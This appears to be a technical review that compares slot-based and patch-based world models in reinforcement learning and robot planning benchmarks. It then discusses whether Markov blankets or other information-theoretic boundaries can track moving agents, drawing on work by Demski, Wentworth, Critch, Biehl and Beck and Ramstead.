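| Task | SOLD | SOLD without slots | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red target | 97.9 | 83.2 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
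| Reach the reddest target | 91.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 | 79.1 |
| Push the red block | 82.8 | 75.2 | 97.1 | 72.7 |
| Pick up the red block | 85.8 | 22.9 | 96.7 | 87.6 |
| Reach the odd one out | 91.8 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 31.4 |
| Reach the only unpaired colour | 69.6 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Push the odd one out | 80.6 | 10.5 | 70.0 | 12.2 |
| Pick up the odd one out | 56.4 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 9.8 |

Slots clearly helped with comparing objects, but DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up a red block. The last row is uncertain because results varied widely among the three training runs.

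The version without slots is a weak control, because the rest of SOLD was designed to process a set of slots and probably works badly with anything else. This version did worse than DreamerV3 on all eight tasks, scoring 22.9 against 96.7 on picking up the red block. The ablation shows that SOLD depends on its slots, but it exaggerates how much worse a well-designed undivided model would be. DreamerV3 is a more informative comparison, and SOLD's average on the odd-one-out tasks was still more than twice DreamerV3's (74.6 against 33.1).

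SOLD also had to keep adjusting its slots as the agent improved. The slot network first learned from random behaviour, in which the robot rarely lifts a block. When the network's weights were frozen at that stage, the block dissolved in its reconstruction as the robot picked it up. Further training during the task fixed this.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* tests STICA, an agent that learns its slots from scratch while it learns to act, on eight first-person navigation tasks in which objects move in and out of view. STICA's average reward was 11.90, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, a world model with a similar transformer but an undivided state. On the simplest task, however, DreamerV3 scored 19.13 and STICA 13.63. The paper suggests that an undivided state may be enough when there are few objects.

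They then removed STICA's parts one at a time on two of the tasks. Replacing TWM's undivided state with slots, and changing nothing else, improved performance only marginally. Letting the networks that choose actions and estimate future reward process the slots separately gave a noticeable gain, and adding a filter that reduces attention to objects irrelevant to the task gave a substantial one. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the agent made decisions. Slots may still be necessary for this benefit, because the filter needs separate vectors for separate objects, but they did not test the filter on image patches.

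COMET, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses a similar filter and plans by searching a tree of possible actions. It builds on the design and training of UniZero, its closest rival with an undivided representation. Across eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score early in training. It learned faster and reached higher final scores than its rivals on two tasks that involve comparing objects, but only matched them at shooting monsters in a video game and at pushing one object with another. It was only moderately good at lifting a block and pushing a cube, and OCDreamer, another slot-based agent, did better on these tasks.

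The COMET researchers blame the last two results on the slots, which sometimes merged the cube with the background. Their slot encoders were trained on images from random behaviour and then frozen, like SOLD's in the version that failed. In the task where one object has to push another, the slots also became inconsistent when objects came close together, which is when predicting their interaction mattered most.

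COMET's early lead is hard to attribute to slots alone, because COMET also differs from UniZero in its filter, its method of combining actions with slots, and its pretrained encoder. For block lifting, that encoder learned from 300,000 images before the agent began its 500,000 steps of practice. The paper does not test UniZero with slots added and everything else unchanged.

### Slots against patches in planning

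The most controlled comparisons between slots and patches use Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The patch-based model, DINO-WM, uses a pretrained vision network called DINOv2 to turn each image into 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers, and learns to predict how these vectors change after an action. To plan, it tries many action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted final image is closest to a picture of the goal.

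*Causal-JEPA* reports the results of replacing parts of this model step by step. All versions start from the same kind of frozen DINOv2 features.

| Model | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with patches | 91.33% |
| Same predictor, with slots | 60.67% |
| Slots and a new predictor | 76.00% |
| Slots, new predictor and object masking | 88.67% |

Replacing patches with slots lowered performance by about 31 percentage points. Most of the recovery came from object masking, a training method that hides most of an object's recent history and has the network reconstruct it from the other objects, the actions and the robot's own position. The final version performed slightly worse than the patch model but used about 1% as many input numbers. Planning for 50 attempts took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for the patch model.

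Masking also greatly affected accuracy on questions about what would have happened in a video of colliding objects if one object had been absent. With the same slots, masking four objects at once during training raised accuracy from 47.68% to 68.81%. With a different slot encoder, masking two objects raised accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but masking four lowered it to 34.06%. The researchers did not test patch models, because the question-answering system requires object vectors.

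Nazirjonov and colleagues give a different explanation for the low score of plain slots on Push-T. The slots in *Causal-JEPA* came from VideoSAUR, an encoder that split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. With slots from SlotContrast, their model succeeded 84.7% of the time without masking or any information about the robot's position. Masking one slot reduced this to 72.0%, and masking two to 34.0%. Masking helped only when they combined the VideoSAUR slots with the robot's position, where it raised success from 73.3% to 85.3%. They conclude that masking compensated for weak slots.

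Their finding that planning improves with slot quality comes from planners trained on slots from successive stages of SlotContrast's training. On Push-T, planning success and the quality of the object outlines had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that better slots help slot-based planning, but not that slots are better than patches. Longer training may also have improved the slots in ways other than outline quality.

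### Why DINO-WM failed at longer tasks

Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) report a much worse result for patches in *Slot-MPC*. They tested four robot tasks over full episodes, using only images. DINO-WM failed all 50 attempts at each task, while their slot-based planner succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button, 52% at pulling a lever, 42% at stacking, and 22% at a harder manipulation task called Square.

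But the two systems also search for actions differently. DINO-WM samples many action sequences. Slot-MPC starts from actions suggested by a policy, a network trained to imitate expert demonstrations, and improves them by following the gradient of the predicted distance to the goal. When Spieler and colleagues gave Slot-MPC a sampling planner, its success rate fell to 4% on the first two tasks and to zero on the others, even with the policy's suggestions. DINO-WM's failure may therefore be due to its planner, so it is weak evidence against patches.

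Their ablations give a better indication of what slots contributed.

| Version | Button | Lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Policy only, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made little difference on the first two tasks but a large difference on stacking and Square. Planning with the world model added nothing to the policy on the first two tasks, and in 50 attempts it added only three successes on stacking and two on Square. The policy also took the slots as input, so most of their benefit probably came through the policy, as in STICA, rather than through better prediction. DreamerV3, which uses an undivided state, matched Slot-MPC on the button and slightly beat it on the lever, although it learned from rewards and its own practice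 instead of recorded data.

The measure of distance to a goal may also favour slots. For $N$ vectors, both types of planner can minimise

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z_i - z_i^{\text{goal}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_i$ is a predicted vector and $z_i^{\text{goal}}$ is the matching vector in the goal picture. If a small cube covers four of 196 patches, those patches make up about 2% of the terms in the sum. If the cube has one of four slots, it makes up 25%. Spieler and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared the slots' outlines instead of their vectors, which gave more weight to the background and large objects. Success fell from 42% to 30% at stacking and from 22% to 10% on Square.

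Slots have a clearer advantage in speed. On the button and lever tasks, DINO-WM took 144 seconds per planning step. Slot-MPC took 4.2 seconds with a sampling planner and 0.4 seconds with its usual planner.

### Unfamiliar scenes, data and scale

One argument for slots is that a model that describes objects separately should cope better when one of them changes. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this by training three planners on scenes with one set of colours, sizes and shapes, then changing one feature at a time. One of the planners, LeWM, compresses the image into a single vector and learns its vision network from scratch.

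On Push-T with new object colours, the slot model performed best, the patch model did moderately worse, and LeWM's performance collapsed. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the slot and patch models stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM handled new colours for the cube and arm, but a different background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to the 48% achieved by random actions. Random actions do so well because the test checks only where the cube ends up. All the models failed on Push-T when an object's shape changed, because a new shape alters how objects push one another.

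LeWM is the only model that has both an undivided state and no pretrained features. DINO-WM also lacks slots but performs well, which suggests that pretrained features provide much of the robustness. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM may not be due to slots, because the slot model used features from DINOv3, a newer version of the vision network.

Spieler and colleagues suggest that slots need less varied training data, since what a model learns about one object may carry over to new combinations of objects. A direct test would train slot and patch models on varying amounts of the same recordings. For now, slots have succeeded mostly in simulated scenes with a handful of objects. Nazirjonov and colleagues used four slots and 18,500 recorded demonstrations for Push-T, and three slots and 10,000 demonstrations for the cube. Large grid models have produced results on much broader video,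 but VideoMAE v2 G's results reflect its size and training data as well as its layout. No experiment here trains a slot model and a patch model of that size on the same real-world footage.

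## Why a Markov blanket has trouble following a moving agent

The slots in those experiments followed objects with varying success, but the experiments didn't test whether a moving object has an exact boundary. A Markov blanket seems a natural candidate, because once you know its values, you can ignore the outside when estimating the inside. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that no blanket of the usual kind can follow an agent whose route depends on what it meets.

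### A block that obeys lamps

A blanket, in the usual sense, is a set of nodes in a causal graph, and the modeller has to choose it before knowing the nodes' values. In a low-level physical model, each node belongs to one place and one time, such as cell 3 at step 5. An agent that reacts to its surroundings passes through different places in different histories. So no single set of nodes can contain the whole agent and nothing else in every history.

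For example, a block starts in cell 0 of a long strip of numbered cells. Each cell $i$ has a lamp $l_i(t)$ that shows L or R, newly chosen at random at each step, and the block moves one cell in the direction that its cell's lamp shows. The law is still local, because whether cell $i$ holds the block at the next step depends only on whether cells $i-1$ and $i+1$ hold it now and what their lamps show.

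| Step | Cells the block may be in | Chance of the likeliest cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3/8 |
| 10 | −10, −8, and so on to 10 (11 cells) | 252/1,024, or about 1/4 |

From step 0 to step 10, the block may occupy any of $1 + 2 + \dots + 11 = 66$ nodes, but in any one history it occupies only 11 of them. A set of all 66 nodes always contains the block, but it also includes 55 nodes of empty space. The only node certain to contain the block is cell 0 at step 0. A set made up of the most likely cell at each step contains the block in about 4.4 of the 11 steps on average.

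The set of 66 nodes has a Markov blanket, since any set of nodes in a causal graph has one. But if a second block starts nearby, it can move into the same region, and the blanket then surrounds both blocks.

The block on the ring caused no such trouble because, once its starting cell is known, the nodes $x_2(0)$, $x_3(1)$, $x_4(2)$ and so on contain that block and nothing else. Demski accepts that a blanket works for an agent that stays still or moves with a predictable direction and speed.

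Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait and see where the block goes before drawing the blanket, because independence is a property of a whole probability distribution. For someone who already knows every value, all the probabilities in $p(s,z\mid b) = p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$ are 0 or 1, so the equation holds however one divides the nodes, and every set counts as a blanket.

### Metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation

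*Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) describes a broader version of the problem, which is how a researcher could pick out a bacterium in an imagined computer model of the entire biosphere. The paper names three features of living things that any method would have to handle.

The first problem is metabolism. If the model consists of particles, the researcher could list the bacterium's particles and follow each one. This worked for a solid block in a particle simulator, but a bacterium keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. If it replaced 5% of its particles every hour, only about 29% of the listed particles would still be inside it after a day. The rest would be waste products, and the list would omit most of the particles that now made up the bacterium. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life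 goes on* (Nave, 2022) makes this turnover the main objection to blankets for organisms, since living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

Motility causes the matching problem for models built from fields, whose variables describe fixed places. A bacterium that swims away leaves those variables behind.

The third feature, counterfactual variation, concerns what might have happened. An animal could walk left or right, or eat the apple and leave the pear, and it would occupy different variables in each case. A biosphere with slightly shifted continents could presumably still support life, but variables that belong to a bacterium in one history might never belong to any organism in another. No division into agent and environment that stays the same across histories can account for this, even if the division changes from step to step. Eisenstat's argument depends on this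 feature. A single timetable of cells can follow the moving block on the ring, but the block on the strip needs a different timetable for each of its 1,024 possible sequences of turns.

Biehl and colleagues apply these tests to earlier proposals. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, treat an individual as a collection of variables that carries information from its past into its future. Their algorithm considers each variable at each time step and adds it to the individual if this makes the individual more self-contained or more autonomous. Because the collection can change at every step, the method copes with metabolism and motility. It fails on counterfactual variation because its measures average over all the values that the variables can take. One such measure is mutual information:

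$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The sum gives a single number for two variables, and that number is the same in every history. On the strip, cell 1 at step 1 holds the block in half of all histories, but an algorithm that relies on the sum has to include the cell in all of them or in none.

Biehl and colleagues reach nearly the opposite verdict on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's 2013 method, which derives a blanket from a record of which particles are interacting at a given moment. This record changes over time and between histories, so they think the method solves the problems of metabolism and counterfactual variation. In a field model, though, each place always interacts with the same neighbours. They do not see how to translate the method to that case, so motility could be a problem.

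Biehl and colleagues find that only Richard Beer's studies of the Game of Life pass all three tests. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and it contains gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Beer analyses spatiotemporal patterns, which specify particular values at particular places and times. A pattern can occur in one history and not in another, so Beer doesn't have to assign a fixed set of cells to the glider. Biehl and colleagues' reservations are that the analysis takes a lot of time and that some of its concepts lack formal definitions. Their own measure also scores patterns within individual histories.

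A follow-up, *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017), uses such patterns to define an action. An entity acts at time $t$ if another possible entity occupies the same variables at $t$, in identical surroundings, but differs from it at $t+1$. The two perform value actions if they occupy the same variables with different values at $t+1$, and extent actions if they occupy different variables.

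The lamp-controlled block performs no action by this definition, because it always moves the same way in the same surroundings. To act, it would need something inside it, such as a memory, that affects which way it moves. Two blocks with different memories could then start in the same cell under the same lamp and move in opposite directions. This is an extent action in the region description, because the blocks end up in different cells, but a value action in the entity description, because only the value of the position $p$ differs.

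Standard models of agents allow only value actions. They represent the agent's memory as one process and the environment as another, and Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), points out that entities in such a model never move from one set of variables to another. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents that can act in extent are superior to agents that act only in value.

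### What the modeller has to decide

Friston's method has other problems even when it can adapt to moving particles. Bruineberg and colleagues examine its best-known example, a simulated "primordial soup" of particles in a thick fluid. The particles exert short-range forces on each other, and a third of them cannot affect the others electrochemically. At the end of the simulation, Friston recorded which particles were affecting which and labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal. Their parents, children and co-parents formed the blanket. When plotted, the blanket looked like a membrane around a cell, which Bruineberg and colleagues consider unsurprising in a dense soup with mostly short-range forces.

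Before identifying the membrane, Friston chose eight internal particles, counted electrochemical influences but not the other forces in the simulation, and assumed that the soup had reached a steady state. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that a modeller must specify which nodes are internal before drawing a blanket. If the modeller labels a different node as internal, the blanket moves. The method therefore can't show where an agent is, because the modeller has already decided that by choosing the internal nodes.

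Co-parents add to the problem because they can put things outside the agent in its boundary. In a knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If the modeller takes the brain's command as the inside, the neurons' firing is its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. If the modeller treats the spinal neurons as internal too, the leg's movement becomes their child, and a person who moves the leg by hand becomes part of the boundary as a co-parent.

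For Bruineberg and colleagues, a perhaps more substantial problem is that independence depends on how detailed the model is. In a more detailed model, the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Each added node moves the nearest cause, and the blanket with it, further into the body, so the blanket's location depends partly on modelling choices. Their main objection is that the literature confuses the original statistical tool, which they call a "Pearl blanket", with a supposedly real boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which they call a "Friston blanket". In their view, the success of Pearl blankets gives no support to Friston blankets.

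This criticism applies to agents that never move, as does one by Aguilera and Buckley (2023), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*. They argue that living systems and their surroundings influence each other in loops, and that these loops create so many dependencies that blankets should be highly unusual. For example, suppose a boundary variable takes a new random value at each step, and both the inside and the outside copy the value it had one step earlier. The inside and the outside then always match, and the boundary's past values explain the match completely, but its present value doesn't explain it at all. Beck and Ramstead avoid this particular difficulty by defining their blankets over whole paths through time instead of over a steady state.

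### Boundaries that are functions of the state

The researcher John Wentworth replied to Demski that the argument applies only to "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes in a graph. The general definition requires only that two groups of variables be independent given a third, which can be any function of the world's state. Demski found the point persuasive and suggested skin temperature and the light falling on the skin as examples. Both are well-defined wherever the body goes, although a physical model would have to calculate them from different places at different times.

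On the strip, the matching variable is the setting of whichever lamp the block is under:

$$r(t) = l_{p(t)}(t), \qquad p(t) = \sum_i i\,x_i(t).$$

If the block has a counter that adds one whenever the lamp above it shows R, with occasional random mistakes, then the other lamps provide no information about the counter beyond what the whole sequence of $r$ provides. The variable $r$ is therefore an exact blanket between the counter and the rest of the strip in all 1,024 histories, even though no fixed set of cells is.

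Andrew Critch had already proposed a definition of this kind in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch divides the complete state of the world into four parts: the viscera $V$ (the inside of a living system), an active boundary $A$ through which the system affects the world, a passive boundary $P$ through which the world affects it, and the environment $E$. Together, the four parts must account for the whole state without overlap. Each part is a function of the world's state and need not be a region of space, so it can depend on where the organism is.

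Critch expects real boundaries to leak and measures the leaks. The inward leak, called infiltration, is

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

The expression after Agg is the information the environment gives about the next state of the inside and the active boundary, beyond what $V$, $A$ and $P$ already provide. Agg combines the values from all the steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. If one bit bypassed the boundary at one step in ten, the average would be 0.1 bits and the maximum 1 bit. Exfiltration measures the outward leak in the same way. Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A living system must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

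On the strip, $V$ is the counter, $P$ is the lamp above the block, and $A$ is empty because the block only responds to the lamps. The environment $E$ contains the remaining lamps and the block's own position, which belongs there because the counter never depends on it directly. With this division, infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero.

Critch's definition thus passes the test of counterfactual variation that a fixed set of cells fails. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a boundary is robust, because both measures depend on how likely each history is. If no history includes a hammer that could smash the counter, the boundary scores zero even though one blow would break it.

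### What a moving variable does to causes

Demski agreed that such variables can be blankets but worried about what they leave out. The original argument was aimed mainly at Critch, who wants boundaries to have inputs and outputs. Inputs and outputs are causal ideas, and a variable computed from the state may have no clear place in the underlying causal graph. Demski reports that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions.

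An intervention on the lamp variable $r$ can be ambiguous. Suppose that at step 5 the block is in cell 3 under a lamp that shows L, while the lamp in cell 7 shows R. An experimenter who wants $r(5)$ to be R can switch the lamp in cell 3, and the block will be in cell 4 at step 6, or carry the block to cell 7, and it will be in cell 8 at step 6. Both interventions set $r(5)$ to R, so the question of where the block would have gone if $r(5)$ had been R has two answers. A single lamp or cell in the original graph doesn't have this ambiguity.

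Another participant in the discussion suggested causal abstraction as a remedy. This means building a second, high-level causal model and a map from the detailed states to its variables. Interventions have to match as well. If an experimenter changes the detailed state, lets it run and then translates the result, the outcome must be the same as if they had translated first and made the matching change in the high-level model.

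A high-level model of the strip could have the variables $p$ and $r$, with the law that $p$ rises by 1 when $r$ is R and falls by 1 when $r$ is L. Setting $r(5)$ to R would then mean switching the lamp in whichever cell the block occupies. In the example, both routes put the block in cell 4. Carrying the block to cell 7 would count as an intervention on $p$, so the two experiments would no longer be confused.

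For the strip, this answers Demski's worry completely. But the boundary is then no longer a set of nodes in the detailed graph, because "switch the lamp above the block" refers to a different lamp in each history. Whether an organism has a high-level model that matches its chemistry this well is a much harder question, and the discussion did not settle it.

### One node for each moment of the agent

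The high-level model uses the only solution that Demski's original argument allowed for ordinary blankets. If the graph has one node for each moment of the agent, wherever the agent is, then moving left or right changes the node's value but not which node represents the agent. One node per neuron would work too. Demski objected that such a graph already contains what amounts to "a node labeled 'you'", so the modeller must have found the agent without the blanket's help.

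Wentworth similarly concluded that the simplest account is missing a piece about "where the agent is", because if nobody knows in advance where the agent will be, nobody knows which function of the state forms its boundary. Demski disagreed with this version because knowing that skin temperature belongs to the blanket doesn't reveal where the skin is.

In the strip example, each of them seems to be right about something different. As Demski says, the definition $r(t) = l_{p(t)}(t)$ doesn't specify which cell the block is in. But the subscript $p(t)$ is the block's position, so anyone calculating $r$ from the cells and lamps has to find the block first. That is trivial when the strip is otherwise empty, but finding an animal in a model made of particles is most of the problem.

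The same disagreement came up over a grasshopper that might hop either way. One commenter held that physics describes objects and treats position as one of their properties, so a hop changes the grasshopper's position but not its boundary. Another asked how an AI system would find those properties.

Demski's objection seems decisive against using blankets to find agents in raw physics, and Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism leads to the same conclusion. The objection is much weaker if another method finds the agent first. A slot model, for example, finds its objects without a blanket, and a blanket around a slot could then show which other variables matter for predicting it. The result would only be as good as the tracking. If the kayaker's slot drifts onto the hull, its blanket will show what affects the hull rather than the kayaker.

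Allowing any function of the state also makes boundaries too easy to find, since a contrived function could assemble an "agent" from unrelated cells. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes a way to rule these out for deterministic grids like the Game of Life. A later region counts as a continuation of an earlier one only if it meets two conditions. First, a short program must be able to locate it, given the grid's rule, the earlier region's location and everything outside that earlier region. Second, for at least three-quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region's contents, it must be possible to identify the change from the later region and at most a few extra bits of information.

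If the strip's starting state included its future lamp settings, one short program could run the rule and report where the block is in every history, even though the position differs between histories. The second condition also separates identical copies, such as blocks A and B on the ring, because a change to one affects its own future and need not affect the other's. Similarity alone would not be enough, since Doubrovinski proves that for a simple object, a series of regions that change very little from step to step can lead anywhere, even through empty space.

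This definition passes only part of the test of counterfactual variation. The later region can vary with the surroundings, but the same region must work for most changes to the object's own contents. If a block's memory determines its turns, changing the memory sends the block to different cells, and the region would have to be large enough to cover many of them. The definition therefore suits a block steered by external lamps better than an agent whose internal state determines where it goes.

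## Methods that infer a moving boundary from data

Demski's objection implies that a modeller must find an agent before drawing a blanket around it, and several researchers have tried to automate that step. They start from a detailed record of the world, such as the position of every molecule in a simulated garden, and look for a score that is better when a boundary stays with a moving object than when it loses the object.

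### The boundary with the shortest summary

In *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), Wentworth imagines such a garden. A user outlines one flower at the start, and a program must be able to list the particles inside it at any later time. Tracking the original molecules or a fixed region fails for the same reasons it fails for a bacterium. Searching for whatever looks like the original fails if the flower wilts or a similar one grows nearby. Following a connected region of dense matter fails if someone submerges the flower in a bucket of water.

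Wentworth instead divides the variables, at all times together, into the inside $X$, a noisy zone around it $Z$, and everything far away $Y$. The noise in $Z$ wipes out most details of $X$ before they can affect $Y$. What survives is a summary $f(X)$, which contains everything about the inside that is relevant far away:

$$p(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid f(X)).$$

A boundary is good if any small change to it would make this summary longer.

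A boundary that loses its object needs a longer summary. Suppose a block has a visible colour, which is one random bit, and a serial number of 100 random bits sealed inside it. If the boundary follows the block, nothing far away depends on the serial number, so the summary is 1 bit long. If the boundary stays behind when the block moves off, the block counts as inside at first and as far away later. The block carries the same 101 bits in both places, so the summary has to include all of them. The relative positions of the cells in a flower are like the serial number, because they stay mostly stable but hardly affect anything at a distance. They also differ between flowers that look alike, so a boundary that jumped from one flower to another would need a longer summary too.

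The block example also illustrates a weakness: the criterion gives a clearer reason to include all of an object than to exclude its surroundings. A boundary that followed the block with an extra centimetre of air on every side would need the same 1-bit summary. A boundary that grew to contain the whole garden would leave nothing far away and need no summary at all, which is presumably why Wentworth asks only for a local minimum.

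Determinism is a more basic difficulty. The criterion relies on one part of the world being informative about another, but an observer who already knows the state of every molecule has nothing to learn. Wentworth suggests that the uncertainty could come from quantum noise, random starting conditions or the observer's own ignorance, but isn't fully satisfied with this, because a superintelligence with perfect knowledge should still be able to use the concept of a flower. The proposed remedy is a causal requirement that the summary also predict what would happen far away if someone intervened on the inside. Rewriting the block's serial number would change the block's own future and nothing else, so the boundary that follows the block keeps its advantage even in a deterministic world.

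Someone could also cheat by drawing a boundary that follows every particle that ever touches the flower. This boundary might catch information that would otherwise escape, and so need an even shorter summary. Wentworth responds by adding the boundary's complexity to the score. Microwaves raise a similar worry, since a physicist could use them to map the flower's interior from three metres away. Wentworth would count the microwaves as part of the noisy zone, because the information they carry soon disappears into random molecular motion unless an instrument is set up to detect them.

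Commenters on the post asked about things that people can point to but that may not be objects. The phrase "this cubic metre of air" is clear, but it doesn't specify where that cubic metre is five minutes later. It could be the same place (the Eulerian choice), the same molecules (the Lagrangian choice), or the original box moved with the wind. Wentworth therefore thinks a method is right not to find an object there. A petal, by contrast, is an object in its own right and should have its own locally shortest summary. The user's initial outline determines whether the program follows the petal or the whole flower.

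Wentworth accepts a flower minus one of its cells as a well-defined object, since a person could keep track of it if asked. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's claim that the user's outline can be rough because a program can adjust it to the nearest local minimum. A flower with a million cells would contain a million objects that each lack one cell, and a rough outline might be nearest to any of them.

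Wentworth proposed a wave as the first test, because it moves, changes shape and keeps passing into new material, but did not run the test. Later work has focused on the summaries rather than on where the boundary lies. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents whose models make the same predictions using different hidden variables, and give conditions under which one agent's variables can always be expressed in terms of the other's. The question about objects was still open in November 2025, when *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* began with the question of why a water bottle seems a more natural thing than its left half.

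### Patterns that are likelier than their parts

Biehl and colleagues, whose three tests for agents rule out any fixed set of variables, score patterns instead of regions. A pattern $x_O$ gives a particular value to each variable in a set $O$, such as "cell 2 is full at step 0 and cell 3 is full at step 1". For a division $\pi$ of the set into parts $b$, the evidence that the pattern belongs together is

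$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O) = \log \frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}.$$

The score is positive if the whole pattern is more likely than it would be if its parts occurred independently. Biehl and colleagues call a pattern integrated if the score is positive for every way of dividing it into parts. Patterns that never occur have a score of zero.

For example, suppose each cell in the ring of eight starts full with probability 1/8, independently of the others, and all the contents move one cell to the right at each step. The table gives scores in bits for four patterns.

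| Pattern | Probability | Score with every value separate | Lowest score for any division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 2, 3 and 4 full at steps 0, 1 and 2 (one block's path) | 1/8 | 6 | 3 |
| Cell 2 full at steps 0, 1 and 2 (a fixed place) | 1/512 | 0 | 0 |
| Cells 2, 3 and 4 empty at steps 0, 1 and 2 (a gap's path) | 7/8 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| One block's path, plus cell 6 full at step 0 | 1/64 | 6 | 0 |

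The measure is higher for the block's path than for the fixed place, even though it has no built-in assumption that blocks move. The gap's path is also integrated, but only weakly, because gaps are common. Adding cell 6 brings in part of a different block, and the score for the division that separates the two blocks drops to zero. The score for the division that separates every value stays at 6 bits, so that score alone would not reveal the mistake.

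Biehl and colleagues expect living things to be more strongly integrated across space than rocks, because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, whereas half a rock is still a rock and such pieces are common. Both should be strongly integrated across time, since a rock at one moment makes a rock in the same place a moment later far more likely.

They tried the idea on the Game of Life, using a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges join. They gave all 65,536 starting grids equal probability and examined patterns that cover steps 8, 9 and 10. A blank grid scored 4.9, and the two highest-scoring histories scored 81.9 and 85.4.

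Next they searched a history with a moving shape for the best pattern that specifies 14 of the 16 cells at each step. Scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the best choice of cells changed from step to step as the shape moved. When they shifted the starting grid down by one cell, the old choice of cells scored only 39.8, while the choice shifted by one cell scored 54.4 again.

These results are weaker than they look. A pattern of 14 cells leaves out only two, so following the shape meant choosing which two to omit. The return to 54.4 was also guaranteed, because every position on the grid is equivalent. More importantly, the researchers calculated the score only for the division that separates every value, and that score failed to detect the stray block on the ring. Checking all divisions of a pattern with 42 values would take more than $10^{37}$ calculations. The researchers had hoped to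 pick out familiar Game of Life shapes, but the grid was too small, and they describe the results as inconclusive for structures relevant to agents.

Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, later proposed such patterns as a formal definition of entities and computed them in full, but only for two very simple systems. The definition is meant to avoid any prior assumption about what an entity looks like, which makes it attractive but also requires an exhaustive, computationally demanding search.

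### Labels that change as the object moves

Beck and Ramstead avoid an exhaustive search by fitting a model. Every region has a blanket, so there are far too many to choose from. Earlier work narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to stay on the same elements, but this excludes flames and waves while still admitting any arbitrary stretch of unlit fuse. Beck and Ramstead drop that requirement and choose among blankets by preferring simple descriptions.

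Their model has a few large-scale hidden variables: $s$ for the surroundings, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside. Each is a short list of numbers, and together they change according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}.$$

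The two zeros stop the inside and the surroundings from influencing each other directly.

Each observed element, such as a point on a fuse, also has a label $\omega_i(t)$ that can change over time. The label says whether the element currently belongs to the surroundings ($S$), the boundary ($B$) or the inside ($Z$), and the element's measurements depend only on the hidden variable that matches:

$$y_i(t) = C_{\omega}\,x_{\omega}(t) + D_{\omega} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_S = s,\quad x_B = b,\quad x_Z = z.$$

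An element can't switch directly between the labels $S$ and $Z$, so it has to spend at least one step in the boundary when moving from one to the other. Each label also has several "roles", with different values of $C$ and $D$. For instance, burnt and unburnt fuse can both belong to the surroundings although their temperatures and fuel levels differ.

Suppose the model predicts a temperature of 0 for the surroundings, 5 for the boundary and 10 for the inside of a flame, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the three labels are equally likely beforehand, a point with a temperature of 6 has about an 86% probability of being boundary, 13% of being flame and 1% of being surroundings. If the point was certainly in the surroundings one step earlier, it can't be in the flame yet, and the probability of boundary rises to about 99%, assuming that it was equally likely to stay in the surroundings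 or join the boundary. The method combines evidence from before and after each moment in this way.

Neither the labels nor the hidden variables are known at the start. The fitting procedure, variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, treats them as independent so that it can estimate the labels from the current hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the new labels. Slot attention similarly alternates between dividing up features and revising slots. The procedure then updates the matrices and repeats. Each update is meant to raise a single score, which is a lower bound on how probable the model makes the data and also penalises unnecessary complexity. Because the procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times for each system, with 50 passes through the data per run, and kept the highest-scoring run.

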